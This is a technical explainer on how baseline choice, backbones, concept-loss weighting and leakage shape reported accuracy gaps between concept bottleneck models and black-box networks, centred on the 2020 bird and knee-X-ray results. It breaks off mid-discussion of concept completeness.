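# How baselines, backbones and reporting choices shape accuracy comparisons between concept bottleneck models and black-box networks

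## What is compared, and how the accuracy gap is calculated

A concept bottleneck model is a neural network that first predicts a set of concepts that people have named, such as the colour of a wing or the shape of a beak, and then computes its answer from those predictions alone. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) gave this kind of model its present name and form. Researchers had built face-recognition and animal-identification systems that worked through named attributes by 2009, but ordinary neural networks, which go straight from image to answer, soon overtook them. That left a suspicion that a model people can read must be less accurate, and papers on concept bottleneck models still routinely report how much accuracy the models lose by relying on concepts. The reported loss depends a good deal on which network the researchers compare the model with.

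Given a photograph x of a crow, the concept predictor g outputs a list of scores, such as 0.97 for black wings and 0.10 for hooked beak. The answer predictor f uses only that list to predict the species, so the whole prediction is f(g(x)). Two birds with identical concept scores must therefore get the same answer, however different they look. The benefit is that a person can inspect the scores behind an answer and correct them. If g wrongly gives black wings a low score, the user can set that score to 1, and f recomputes the species.

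Task accuracy is the share of test images for which f(g(x)) is the right species. Concept accuracy is the share of concept predictions that g gets right, averaged over concepts. High concept accuracy can be misleading on CUB, a benchmark of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species with attribute labels. In the version that Koh and colleagues prepared, absent concepts outnumber present ones by about nine to one, so a predictor that always answered "absent" would score around 90%. Much of the evidence comes from CUB, which *Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026) found in 72 of the 123 papers it surveyed.

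Concept bottleneck models can be expected to lose some task accuracy. *What's in the Bottle?*, a survey by Knab, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), notes that the design assumes the image holds no further information about the answer once the concepts are known. Concept lists are often too incomplete for this to be true. For example, a model will struggle to identify reptiles from a list without "scales" (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026, *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*). But concept labels can also improve accuracy, because they give the model extra information during training.

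### Backbones, baselines and training

Researchers seldom train an image classifier from scratch. *Battle of the Backbones* (Goldblum, Souri and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual system as a backbone, which turns an image into a list of numbers called features, and a small head on top that does the task. The backbone is normally pretrained on a large collection of images, and its quality depends mainly on its architecture, pretraining algorithm and pretraining data. In a concept bottleneck model, the backbone is part of g. Researchers can freeze the backbone, leaving its weights as they are and training only the layers above, or fine-tune it by continuing to train its weights on the task. A linear probe is a single linear classifier trained on the features of a frozen backbone, without concepts.

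The black-box baseline is the network without a concept constraint that supplies the other half of the comparison. It has no fixed form. Koh and colleagues use the same network with the concept part of the training switched off. Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, use a linear probe on the same image encoder, while *AnyBottle* (2026) measures its gap against the black-box network that acts as teacher to its own bottleneck model. Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022), in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, use linear probes on some datasets and ready-made trained classifiers on others, and print both in one row under the name "original model". (The letters vary as well. In that paper f is the backbone and g the answer predictor, the reverse of the usage above.)

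There are three ways to train the two halves. Independent training fits f on the true concepts and g on the images, separately. Sequential training fits g first and then fits f on the concepts that g predicts. Joint training fits both at once by minimising

$$L_{\text{task}} + \lambda \, L_{\text{concept}}$$

where the first term penalises wrong answers, the second penalises wrong concepts, and the concept weight λ sets how much the second counts. As λ falls to zero, the model turns into an ordinary black box; as λ grows very large, joint training approaches sequential training. Joint training also leaves room for leakage, that is, for information about the answer to pass through the concept scores beyond what the named concepts mean.

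The concept bottleneck models fall into three families, according to where their concepts come from. The original models, introduced by Koh and colleagues, learn concepts from labels that people have attached to the training images. Post-hoc models, introduced by Yuksekgonul and colleagues, project the features of an already trained network onto one vector for each concept. *Label-free Concept Bottleneck Models* (Oikarinen, Das and colleagues, 2023) introduced the third family, which needs no human concept labels. A language model lists the concepts, and CLIP, a vision-language model that scores how well a phrase fits an image, provides the training signal for them.

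### The gap and its two parts

The accuracy gap is black-box accuracy minus concept bottleneck accuracy, in percentage points. It is negative when the bottleneck model is better. For papers that report error rates, the gap is bottleneck error minus black-box error. A four-point gap means a fifth more mistakes when accuracy falls from 80% to 76%, but three times as many when it falls from 98% to 94%.

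Trouble starts when the two models have different backbones. Suppose the bottleneck model uses backbone A and the black box uses backbone B. Then

$$\text{Black}_B - \text{Concept}_A = (\text{Black}_A - \text{Concept}_A) + (\text{Black}_B - \text{Black}_A)$$

where each word stands for the accuracy of that kind of model and the subscript for its backbone. The first bracket is the cost of the bottleneck on backbone A. The second is the difference between the two backbones when neither has a bottleneck. Some invented round numbers show how much this can matter.

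| Invented accuracies | Backbone A | Backbone B |
|---|---|---|
| Black box | 80% | 90% |
| Concept bottleneck model | 76% | 87% |

If a paper compares a bottleneck model on backbone A with a black box on backbone B, it reports a gap of 14 points, but only 4 of them come from the bottleneck and the other 10 come from the weaker backbone. If another paper compares a bottleneck model on B with an older black box on A, the gap is 80 minus 87, or −7, and the paper can truthfully report that its interpretable model beats the black box. The bottleneck still lowers accuracy by 3 points on B, but the stronger backbone raises it by 10.

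The formula always holds because the accuracy of the black box on A is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels. Using the formula requires knowing that accuracy, where A is the bottleneck's own backbone. If a paper omits it, readers can't split the gap from the published numbers. Tapli and colleagues report a linear probe for each backbone they test, next to the bottleneck models on the same backbone.

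The bottleneck lowers accuracy by 4 points on A and 3 on B, so its effect depends on the backbone. The second bracket may combine several effects, because two backbones may differ in architecture, size and pretraining data all at once. Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) acknowledge this problem in their own experiments in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*. They changed backbones to vary how much of the image each feature covers, noted that the swap may change other things too, and declined to read the results as an exact causal decomposition.

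### What has to match

Even with one backbone on both sides, the first bracket measures the bottleneck alone only if everything else is equal. Seven things need checking.

- The backbone, which includes the size and cropping of the images. A photograph cropped tightly around a bird gives the network more detail of the bird than one that is mostly sky.
- Pretraining. The name "ResNet" fixes an architecture and leaves this open. Researchers have pretrained ResNets on labelled photographs, on unlabelled ones and, in CLIP, on images paired with text, and the resulting features differ.
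- Fine-tuning. If a team fine-tunes its bottleneck model on birds and uses a linear probe on frozen features as the baseline, only one of the two backbones has adapted to birds. The gap will probably come out too small. The opposite mismatch inflates it.
- Supervision, meaning everything that either model learns from in training besides the images and the answers.
- The form of the final layer. It may be linear or have several layers of its own, and it may be sparse, with each class depending on only a few inputs so that a person can read it. Such a restriction can cost accuracy whether or not the inputs are concepts.
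- The tuning budget, or how many combinations of learning rate and other settings the researchers tried for each model before reporting the best. Goldblum and colleagues kept this fair by searching the same number of settings for every backbone. With joint training it is easy to slip, because λ is one more setting to search and the black box has no counterpart to it.
- The test split. Both models need the same test images, and the same images for training and for choosing settings.

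A matched baseline is a black box that shares the bottleneck model's backbone, pretraining, data and tuning budget. This removes most of the differences between the two models, but they can still differ in supervision and in the final layer, which are the easiest differences to overlook.

Models in the original family train on concept labels, while ordinary black boxes do not. To remove this difference in supervision, a multitask baseline trains an unconstrained network on the concept labels as a side task, without requiring it to use them for its answer. The comparison also depends on whether the labels describe each image or each class. In CUB as first published, one crowdworker marked 312 attributes on each photograph. Koh and colleagues found these labels noisy, so they took a majority vote within each species and kept the 112 attributes that held for at least ten species. After the vote,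 every crow is labelled as having black wings, even if its wings are out of view. Saralajew and colleagues note that a model could get all of these class-level concepts right by recognising the species and looking the concepts up, a shortcut that per-image labels do not allow. Two teams can therefore both report "CUB, 112 concepts" after training on quite different information. In the label-free family, the extra supervision comes from a vision-language model that was trained on a much larger dataset.

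The width of the black box's final layer also affects what the gap measures. If a concept model has a bottleneck of 112 concepts and the black box must also pass through 112 numbers, the gap measures the accuracy lost by tying those numbers to concepts. If the black box can be wider, the gap also includes the accuracy lost by narrowing the layer. Espinosa Zarlenga builds a black box from a bottleneck network by adding 500 unconstrained units next to the concept units and setting λ to zero. This gives it the same capacity as the study's hybrid models, which have extra units of the same kind. It is wider than a plain bottleneck model, so the gap between those two includes both losses. Either choice is defensible, provided the paper states which one it made.

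CUB has official training and test sets but no validation set for choosing settings. Koh and colleagues held out a fifth of the training photographs to choose theirs, then retrained on all of them. A team that skips the retraining has a fifth fewer photographs to learn from, in a dataset with only about 30 training images per species. The test set is also small, with a little under 6,000 photographs. An accuracy near 80% on that many images has a sampling error of about half a point, so a gap of a few tenths of a point on CUB is weak evidence that one model is more accurate than another.

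### Cost of the bottleneck, or cost to the user

All these conditions are needed to answer a causal question: how much accuracy would this network lose if one added a concept bottleneck and changed nothing else? A hospital deciding what to install wants to know instead how much accuracy it would give up by choosing the interpretable model over the best alternative. The right baseline for that decision is the best available black box, whatever its backbone or training. In the invented example, the causal answer on backbone A is 4 points, and the practical answer is 14 for somebody who can only get the bottleneck model on A. Both figures are correct, but it would be wrong to report the 14 points as the accuracy lost by using concepts.

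Goldblum and colleagues made much the same distinction for backbones in general. Public backbones differ in architecture, pretraining data and how they were tuned, so an exact like-for-like comparison was not possible. They argued that comparing the backbones as released was still the relevant test for practitioners, who have to choose among the same ones.

The practical question can also take in what the user does with the model. Skirzyński and colleagues consider tasks in which an expert checks the concepts and makes the final decision, and they define the gain of a bottleneck model as its accuracy after a person has corrected some concepts, minus the accuracy of the black box:

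$$\text{Gain} = \text{accuracy after corrections} - \text{black-box accuracy}$$

The sign in this comparison is the reverse of the accuracy gap's, and the bottleneck model gets human help that the black box does not. That makes the comparison an unfair measure of how the bottleneck affects a network, but a reasonable measure of what a clinic gets from buying the system, as long as the clinic has someone to make the corrections.

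A practical gap also goes out of date, because it widens when a better black box appears, even if the bottleneck has not changed. It can shrink again if someone rebuilds the bottleneck model on the new backbone, but some methods do not allow this. Oikarinen and colleagues note that a post-hoc model which takes its concept vectors from CLIP's text encoder works only with CLIP's own image encoder as the backbone. If a stronger backbone exists, a user of that method also loses the accuracy it would add. That loss is a drawback of the method, although the concept bottleneck does not cause it.

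## The 2020 study of birds and knee X-rays: one backbone, several gaps

Koh and colleagues tested concept bottleneck models on two tasks and avoided unequal backbones by starting every model within a task from the same pretrained network. The study includes three bottleneck models and three black boxes, and only one of the black boxes learned from the concept labels. The accuracy gap between bottleneck and black-box models still depends on which ones are compared, and on birds it ranges from 2.4 to 8.1 points.

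### Two tasks and six models

The bird task is to identify which of 200 species appears in a photograph from the CUB dataset, using 112 concepts. Koh and colleagues took an Inception-v3 backbone pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and fine-tuned the whole backbone on the bird photographs. A single linear layer predicted the species from the concept scores. They averaged the concept labels by species, and Saralajew and colleagues later found that the averaged labels match the original per-photograph labels only about 82% of the time.

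The knee task uses 36,369 X-rays from 4,172 patients in the Osteoarthritis Initiative, which follows people who have knee arthritis or are at high risk of it. The model predicts the Kellgren-Lawrence grade, a standard measure of how severe the arthritis looks on an X-ray. Grades normally run from 0 to 4, but most knees at grade 0 could not be told apart from those at grade 1 by their concept labels, so the researchers merged the two grades and used a scale from 0 to 3. The ten concepts describe signs that radiologists look at when they assign the grade, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. The original list had eighteen concepts, but the researchers dropped the eight rarest, partly because including them had made the bottleneck models less accurate. The backbone was ResNet-18, also pretrained on ImageNet. The researchers fine-tuned its last 12 convolutional layers and put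 a small three-layer network between the concepts and the grade.

Because the grades are numbers on a scale, the study measures knee predictions by root mean square error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared difference between the predicted and true grades. Lower is better, and an RMSE of 0.4 means predictions typically miss by about four tenths of a grade.

Three of the six models are bottleneck models, one for each way of training. The standard model has the same layers, including a narrow layer with one unit per concept, but it is trained only on the answers, so those units need not represent the concepts. The "no bottleneck" model leaves out the narrow layer and predicts the answer directly from the backbone. The multitask model predicts the concepts from its last layer as a side task. The figures after ± are two standard deviations over training runs with different random seeds.

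| Model | Bird error | Knee RMSE |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 24.0% ± 1.2 | 0.435 ± 0.024 |
| Sequential | 24.3% ± 0.6 | 0.418 ± 0.004 |
| Joint | 19.9% ± 0.6 | 0.418 ± 0.004 |
| Standard | 17.5% ± 0.8 | 0.441 ± 0.006 |
| No bottleneck layer | 17.3% ± 0.3 | 0.443 ± 0.008 |
| Multitask | 16.2% ± 0.2 | 0.425 ± 0.010 |

### The gaps on birds

Subtracting each black-box error from each bottleneck error gives nine gaps, in percentage points.

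| Bottleneck model | Against standard | Against no bottleneck layer | Against multitask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 6.5 | 6.7 | 7.8 |
| Sequential | 6.8 | 7.0 | 8.1 |
| Joint | 2.4 | 2.6 | 3.7 |

All nine gaps are positive and larger than the variation between seeds. On the CUB test set, the smallest gap amounts to about 140 extra misidentified birds and the largest to about 470. The joint model makes 14% more mistakes than the standard model, and the sequential model makes 50% more than the multitask model.

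The first two columns show that removing the narrow layer from the standard model changes its error by 0.2 points, which is well within the variation between seeds. So forcing the image through 112 numbers barely affects accuracy on this task, and the loss comes from requiring those numbers to represent concepts.

The training method makes a bigger difference than the choice of black box. Joint training is 4.4 points more accurate than sequential training, whereas the multitask baseline is only 1.3 points more accurate than the standard one. The independent and sequential models get 96.6% of the 112 concepts right, which still leaves nearly four wrong per photograph. This could explain their low accuracy, since closely related species may differ in only a few concepts. A joint model can adjust its concept scores to help the final layer. Espinosa Zarlenga found on the same dataset that shortening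 the concept list hurts independent models more than models that can pass extra information through their scores.

### What the concept labels contribute

The joint model trains on concept labels that the standard model never receives, so comparing the two mixes a possible benefit, the extra labels, with a possible cost, the restriction that the answer must go through the concepts. The multitask model has the labels without the restriction, so it can separate the two:

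$$\text{Joint} - \text{Standard} = (\text{Joint} - \text{Multitask}) + (\text{Multitask} - \text{Standard})$$

where each word stands for that model's error. On birds this gives

$$2.4 = 3.7 + (-1.3)$$

Concept labels lower the error of an unconstrained network by 1.3 points. Making the answer depend on the concepts then raises it by 3.7 points. The familiar 2.4-point gap is the net of these two changes, so it understates the second by about a third.

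The multitask model is the closest thing in the study to a matched baseline. It shares the bottleneck models' backbone, pretraining, images and labels, and the researchers searched over the weight on its concept loss, as they did for the joint model. The gaps from this baseline, 3.7 points for the joint model and about 8 points for the other two, are the better estimates of how much the bottleneck itself reduces accuracy.

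On knees, where several of the gaps are negative, the same subtraction changes the story more.

| Bottleneck model | Against standard | Against no bottleneck layer | Against multitask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | −0.006 | −0.008 | +0.010 |
| Sequential | −0.023 | −0.025 | −0.007 |
| Joint | −0.023 | −0.025 | −0.007 |

The joint model's RMSE is 0.023 (about 5%) lower than the standard model's, and their ranges over seeds do not overlap. But the multitask model, which has no bottleneck, also beats the standard model, by 0.016. The joint model's remaining advantage of 0.007 is smaller than the multitask model's spread of 0.010. Any network that trains on the same labels can thus get about 70% of the bottleneck's apparent benefit, and the rest may be chance. The independent model varies so much between seeds, from about 0.411 to 0.459, that its range includes every other model's average.

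The knee results show no loss of accuracy from the bottleneck, but no clear gain either. This makes sense because radiologists assign the grade by looking at signs that are on the concept list, so a model that predicts from the concepts alone is missing little information. Birders use the attributes in CUB too, but a photograph contains much more information about a species than 112 yes-or-no answers.

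The mismatch in labels affects other comparisons in the study. When the researchers trained on smaller samples, a sequential model with about a quarter of the knee X-rays did as well as the standard model with all of them. But the sequential model had eleven labels for each X-ray (the grade and ten concepts) and the standard model had one, so the sequential model still used about 2.75 times as many labels. Koh and colleagues present this as a trade of more labels for fewer images, which is reasonable, particularly in medicine, where a new image may require an invasive procedure. The result is weaker evidence that the bottleneck itself makes learning more efficient.

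In another experiment, the researchers pasted each bird onto a new background. During training, each species had its own kind of background, so all robins might appear against the sky. At test time, the researchers shuffled the backgrounds. The standard model's error rose to 62.7%, while the joint model's was 48.2%, or 14.5 points lower. The researchers explain that many species share each concept, so each concept appears against many backgrounds in training and the model is less likely to associate it with any one of them. This could partly help a multitask model too, although its species prediction could still draw on the background. The published results don't include a multitask model for this experiment, so they can't show how much of the 14.5 points comes from the concept labels and how much from the bottleneck.

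Their mathematical analysis makes the same comparison. It treats a simplified case in which the concepts are a linear function of the input plus noise, and the answer is a linear function of the concepts plus noise. Let d be the number of input dimensions, k the number of concepts, and r the variance of the noise in the concepts divided by the variance of the noise in the answer. A model's excess error is the amount by which its squared error exceeds the lowest achievable one. As the training set grows,

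$$\frac{\text{excess error, independent bottleneck}}{\text{excess error, standard}} \le \frac{k/d + r}{1 + r}$$

With 10 concepts, 100 input dimensions and a tenth as much noise in the concepts as in the answer, the right-hand side is about 0.18, so the bottleneck model has less than a fifth of the standard model's excess error. It can learn most of the mapping from the cleaner concept labels and needs the noisier answers only to learn the ten weights that map the concepts to the answer. However, the proof assumes that the input affects the answer only through the concepts and that the standard model gets no concept labels, so we can't infer much from it about how the bottleneck model would compare with a multitask network.

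Hayashi and Sawada (2023), in *Bayesian Generalization Error in Linear Neural Networks with Concept Bottleneck Structure*, did include the multitask model in their theory because, like a bottleneck model, it learns from inputs, concepts and outputs. They proved that in three-layer linear networks, the bottleneck drastically changes how error on new data behaves compared with a standard network, while the multitask model does not. This supports treating extra labels and a bottleneck as two separate changes, though results for linear networks can't predict the size of a gap on bird photographs.

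### Is the multitask model a fair baseline?

One objection is that concept labels are part of the method Koh and colleagues proposed, and nobody complains when a new method beats an old one by using more information. On this view, the standard model is the right baseline because it is what people would otherwise build.

That reply makes sense for a team that has no concept labels and would collect them only to build a bottleneck model. For that team, the combined effect of adding labels and a bottleneck is 2.4 points more error on birds and 0.023 less RMSE on knees. But once the team has the labels, it can also train a multitask model without any further labelling. In the knee dataset radiologists had already labelled the signs, and in CUB the attributes came with the photographs. For anyone who already has labels, the multitask model is an alternative, and leaving it out of the comparison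 understates how much accuracy the bottleneck loses.

The other objection is that a multitask model puts its concept predictions on a side branch, so a radiologist who corrects one does not change the predicted grade. Koh and colleagues gave this as their reason for concentrating on the standard model in the rest of the study. It is a good reason to prefer a bottleneck model, and a user may happily give up 3.7 points of accuracy to be able to make corrections, but it doesn't reduce the accuracy gap.

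Later work has also weakened the claim that only a bottleneck allows corrections. In *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models*, Laguna, Marcinkevičs and colleagues (2024) trained a small probe to read concepts from the inner activations of a finished black box. When a user corrects a concept, their procedure searches for nearby activations from which the probe would read the corrected value, and the rest of the network computes a new answer from those. On chest X-rays, ordinary black boxes hardly responded to such corrections, but black boxes fine-tuned for the purpose responded better than joint bottleneck models. Multitask fine-tuning did not achieve this, and on synthetic data with an incomplete concept list it left the network less responsive than no fine-tuning. The objection therefore still holds for the plain multitask model, but not for black boxes in general.

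With only two datasets, it is less certain how often concept labels improve a black box. Laguna and colleagues fine-tuned black boxes on concept labels for a small validation set and measured the area under the precision-recall curve, where 1 is perfect. On animal photographs, the joint bottleneck model scored 0.892, the plain black box 0.926 and the multitask version 0.938. This is the same order as on birds, although the last two scores are within each other's spread. On chest X-rays, the multitask version scored 0.696, slightly below the plain black box at 0.706. *Concept Bottleneck Model with Additional Unsupervised Concepts* (2022) compared a bottleneck model with multitask models on driving scenes. The multitask models, especially those that used local image features, were better at choosing the driving action and worse at naming the concepts, but according to the paper the results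 are not directly comparable. The 1.3-point difference on birds therefore applies to one dataset and one backbone, and a matched comparison has to measure the effect of the labels each time.

### How well "competitive" fits the numbers

According to the abstract, the bottleneck models achieve "competitive accuracy with standard end-to-end models" on both tasks. For knees, this claim is if anything modest, because two of the three bottleneck models are clearly better than the standard model and none is clearly worse than the multitask model. For birds, it depends on which models are compared. The joint model's accuracy of 80.1% is close enough to the standard model's 82.5% for many purposes. The sequential model's 75.7% is harder to call competitive with the multitask model's 83.8%, since the multitask model makes a third fewer mistakes.

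The word makes more sense in the context of 2020, because earlier concept-based systems had been much less accurate than ordinary networks. The study showed that a modern network with a bottleneck in the middle could keep nearly all of its accuracy on one task and lose none on another.

The paper is also more careful in some places than in others. In the caption to its main table, it calls all three bottleneck models comparable to standard ones, and in the text it reports no overall trade-off between task accuracy and concept accuracy. In a figure caption, however, it acknowledges that on CUB "there is some trade-off". The text also states that the independent and sequential models do worse on birds, but that the joint model "closes most of the gap". This is right against the standard model, since joint training removes 4.4 of the sequential model's 6.8-point gap, or about 65%. Against the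 multitask model, it removes 4.4 of 8.1 points, or only a little over half.

### How later papers cite the study

Some later papers cite the study as evidence that concept models perform as well as black-box networks. Margeloiu, Ashman and Bhatt (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, wrote that these models had shown "comparable performance" to standard learning "in some settings", which is a fair summary. Sinha and Zhang (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models*, went further and credited the study with demonstrating that any deep classification backbone can become an "equivalent" explainable model. If "equivalent" refers to accuracy, two datasets cannot support such a general claim, and the bird results contradict it.

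Other papers reach the opposite conclusion. Yuksekgonul and colleagues build on the study and list accuracy among the limitations of concept bottleneck models, which they say often fall short of an unrestricted network. Oikarinen and colleagues describe the accuracy of existing models, including this one, as "often significantly lower" than a standard network's, especially on more complex datasets. Their table of methods marks the 2020 model "No" under "Preserves accuracy", which matches the study's bird results but not its knee results. The general claim that concept bottlenecks reduce accuracy has persisted, appearing in *Auxiliary Losses for Learning Generalizable Concept-based Models* (2023) and in the work of Tapli and colleagues, who say that the restriction often lowers accuracy relative to end-to-end models.

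The two readings suit different arguments. Margeloiu and colleagues were questioning whether the concepts mean anything, which they could do without disputing the accuracy. Yuksekgonul and colleagues and Oikarinen and colleagues were introducing more accurate methods, motivated by an existing shortfall. I don't think either side needed to misread the table, since it supports both claims, depending on the column and the row. The ranking of training methods also depends on the task. Hayashi and Sawada cite the study for the claim that joint training gives the highest classification performance. This is true on birds, but on knees sequential training does exactly as well.

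The 2020 table is still useful for comparing models that were trained together, but its accuracies are out of date. *Concept-wise Attention for Fine-grained Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports 89.13% on CUB for a bottleneck model, nine points above the 2020 joint model's 80.1% and also above its own linear probe. Saralajew and colleagues trained a joint model with ResNet-18 in place of Inception-v3 and got 72.6%, 7.5 points below the 2020 result. They changed more than the backbone, but a difference of that size suggests that comparing a new black box with the old 80.1% would be misleading.

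The multitask row has had less influence than it should have. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses a black box trained only on class labels as its "gold standard", with 91.9% accuracy on CUB, and describes this as the highest accuracy a concept bottleneck model could reach if it trained only to predict the class. That figure is a fine practical target, but it may be too low as a ceiling for models that also learn from concept labels, since adding these labels raised an unconstrained network's accuracy by 1.3 points in the 2020 study.

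## Joint training and the weight given to concept accuracy

The joint model's 2.4-point gap on birds is for one setting of the concept weight λ. The same network trained on the same photographs with a different λ would have had a different gap.

Joint training adjusts the weights of the concept predictor g and of the answer predictor f. The concept loss depends only on g, so λ never acts on f directly. At each step f moves in whatever direction lowers the task loss, while g follows a mixture of the two losses:

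$$\text{change in } g \;\propto\; -\left(\nabla_g L_{\text{task}} + \lambda \, \nabla_g L_{\text{concept}}\right)$$

When λ is zero, the concept term vanishes, leaving the standard model. As λ grows, the concept term outweighs the task term. Then g learns almost entirely from the concept labels, and f learns to predict the species from g's scores, as in sequential training. Even a very large λ does not lead to independent training, because f still learns from predicted scores instead of the true concepts.

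On birds, the sequential model is 6.8 points less accurate than the standard model, so a team that chooses λ freely can report more or less any gap between 0 and 6.8 points.

### How Koh and colleagues chose λ

Koh and colleagues tried several values of λ and reported the model with the highest task accuracy among those that kept high concept accuracy on the validation set. This gave λ = 0.01 for birds and λ = 1 for knees. The rule has no cut-off for "high", though a cut-off would hardly have mattered on birds, where the joint model was better than the sequential model at species and also slightly better at concepts (3.1% wrong against 3.4%). In a case like this, the rule comes close to picking whichever λ gives the smallest gap in task accuracy with the black-box network.

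Even a weight of 0.01 produces accurate concepts, probably in part because many settings of g and f classify the species equally well. A lightly weighted concept loss can then be enough to favour the settings that also predict the concepts well. The bird concept labels also help because they are assigned by species, so a network that recognises the species can predict them without further information.

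The researchers also plotted task error against concept error and found little trade-off between them, though the knee models show a small one. The joint and sequential knee models have the same task error, but average concept error is 0.543 for the joint model and 0.527 for the sequential model. The plot overstates how far the standard models are from the concepts. Their units have no assigned meaning, so the plot gives them the concept error of random guessing for birds and of a constant guess for knees. When the researchers trained a linear probe to read the concepts out of the standard bird model, it got 9.3% wrong. Always answering "absent" would give about the same error, although the probe did find some of the concepts that were present.

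Average concept error doesn't show whether f uses the concepts as a person would. To test this, the researchers replaced predicted concepts with the true ones and had f predict again. On the knee task, correcting two concepts cut the RMSE from above 0.4 to about 0.3 for the main models. They also trained a joint knee model with λ = 0.01 as a control. Its concept scores matched the true concepts less well, and correcting them, as a radiologist might, slightly raised its error.

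The λ of 0.01 chosen for birds failed for knees. The same value has different effects in the two tasks because λ multiplies a sum over concepts, and the losses have different scales. For birds, the sum has 112 terms. If we ignore the study's adjustment for rare concepts, a model that gives every concept a probability of one half has a loss of ln 2, or 0.69, on each. The total is about 78, which λ = 0.01 reduces to 0.78. Guessing evenly among 200 species gives a task loss of ln 200, or 5.3, so at the start of training the concept term is about a seventh of the task term.

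The knee model sums squared errors over ten concepts, each rescaled to a variance of 1, so always guessing the average gives a concept loss of 10. Grades run from 0 to 3, so always guessing the average grade gives a mean squared error of at most 2.25. With λ = 1, the concept term therefore starts at more than four times the task term.

Readers can't tell from λ alone how much weight training gave to concept accuracy, because that also depends on the number of concepts and on whether the code adds or averages their losses. A team that averaged the losses for the 112 bird concepts instead of adding them would need λ = 1.12 to reproduce λ = 0.01. A team that added the losses and used the same λ, but had only 22 concepts, would give the concepts about a fifth of the original total weight.

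### Raw scores and probabilities

The joint bird model's error also depends on what its concept predictor passes to f. In the first model, the predictor passes raw scores, which can be any positive or negative number. Koh and colleagues trained a second joint model, with the same λ, that uses a sigmoid function to turn each score into a probability between 0 and 1 before passing it to f. This raised the error from 19.9% to 22.4% and roughly doubled the gap with the standard model, from 2.4 to 4.9 percentage points.

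They suspected that converting the scores to probabilities makes training harder. Raw scores may also leave more room for information besides whether a concept is present. For example, raw scores of 4 and 8 correspond to probabilities of 0.982 and 0.9997, so both mean the concept is almost certainly present. A linear final layer can use the difference of 4 between the raw scores, but it would need a much larger weight to use the difference of 0.018 between the probabilities.

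The choice between probabilities and raw scores matters for users because they can correct a probability by setting it to 0 or 1. No raw score means "true" in the same way, so the researchers used the 95th percentile of a concept's raw scores in training for "present" and the 5th percentile for "absent". Corrections improved the independent and sequential bird models but not the joint model, except in the version of it that uses probabilities.

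The bird model with the 2.4-point gap gained nothing from having its concepts corrected. The version with probabilities responded to corrections and had a gap of 4.9 points. The independent model responded best and had a gap of 6.5 points. The tests favoured every model because they corrected related attributes together, such as all the wing colours, and assumed that the person making the corrections never makes a mistake.

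### How a concept score can carry the answer

Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022), describe a classifier that has to tell cats from dogs using only the concepts "fur" and "tail". Both animals have both, so the concepts as named can't separate them. A joint model can do so anyway by making one score slightly higher than the other. With invented numbers, it might work like this:

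| Animal | Fur | Tail | Fur minus tail | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.95 | 0.90 | +0.05 | Cat |
| Dog | 0.90 | 0.95 | −0.05 | Dog |
| Dog, after a user sets fur to 1 | 1.00 | 0.95 | +0.05 | Cat |
| Dog, after a user sets both to 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | Coin toss |

Before any correction, concept accuracy and task accuracy are both 100%. The user then correctly confirms that the dog has fur, and the model changes its right answer to a wrong one.

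This arrangement can lower the training loss. Suppose f multiplies the difference by 100, which gives the right animal a probability above 99%. The task loss falls from 0.693, the value for a coin toss, to 0.007, while the concept loss rises by 0.054 compared with a model that gives 0.95 to both concepts. The total loss therefore falls whenever λ is below about 12.7. At a higher λ, the model can shrink the difference to 0.01 and have f multiply it by 500, which lowers the total loss for any λ below about 65. In a real network, noise in the scores and penalties on large weights limit how small the difference can get.

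Leakage of this kind makes the accuracy gap smaller, and neither task accuracy nor concept accuracy gives it away.

### Leakage without joint training

Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) showed in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* that training g first, without the task labels, isn't enough to fix this. They took images of handwritten digits, removed every 4 and 5, and kept equal numbers of odd and even digits. Their two concepts were "is a 4" and "is a 5". Both were false for every image, so the true concept values couldn't be used to predict odd or even with more than 50% accuracy. They trained g on the concepts, froze it, and then trained f to predict odd or even from g's probabilities, and f reached 69% accuracy.

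The probability that a digit is a 4 depends on how far the image lies from the network's boundary between 4s and other digits. That distance reflects the digit's general shape. In this dataset, the single direction along which the images vary most predicts odd or even with 86% accuracy, and the "is a 4" score follows this direction fairly closely, with a correlation of −0.72. Since g was never trained on the task, its scores contained information about the answer only incidentally, and f learned to use it.

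Joint training approaches sequential training as λ grows, so a high λ can't guarantee that the scores hold only their named concepts. It does remove the pressure on g to put the answer there, and the researchers' next experiment suggests how strong that pressure can be. They generated data with three independent yes-or-no concepts, where the answer is "yes" if at least two are true. A joint model that had only two of the concepts still reached an area under the ROC curve (AUC) of 0.999, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing, compared with 0.875 for a network that received the true values of the same two concepts.

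That 0.875 is also the theoretical limit for two true concepts. They settle the answer only when they agree, which is half the time. Otherwise the third concept decides and the model has to guess, which gives exactly 0.875. Anything higher came from information about the missing concept, which each of the two scores predicted with an AUC of about 0.75. This model would have almost no accuracy gap with a perfect black box, although its named concepts can't support that accuracy.

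Mahinpei and colleagues also added an extra, unlabelled unit to the model, hoping it would represent the missing concept. The unit did not do so reliably, and sometimes held information about the two labelled concepts instead.

### Hard concepts

The example with fur and tail depends on soft concepts, which are scores that can take any value between 0 and 1. With hard concepts, f receives only a yes or no for each concept, so it cannot distinguish cats from dogs. Hard concepts usually lower accuracy, and Havasi and colleagues traced the loss to two causes.

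One is an incomplete concept list. They measured completeness by comparing how much the concepts reveal about the answer with how much the concepts and the image reveal together:

$$C = \frac{I(y; c)}{I(y; c, x)}$$

Here, I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. In the three-concept task, two true concepts determine the answer half the time, so they provide half of the one bit needed. If the input completely determines the answer, C is 0.5.

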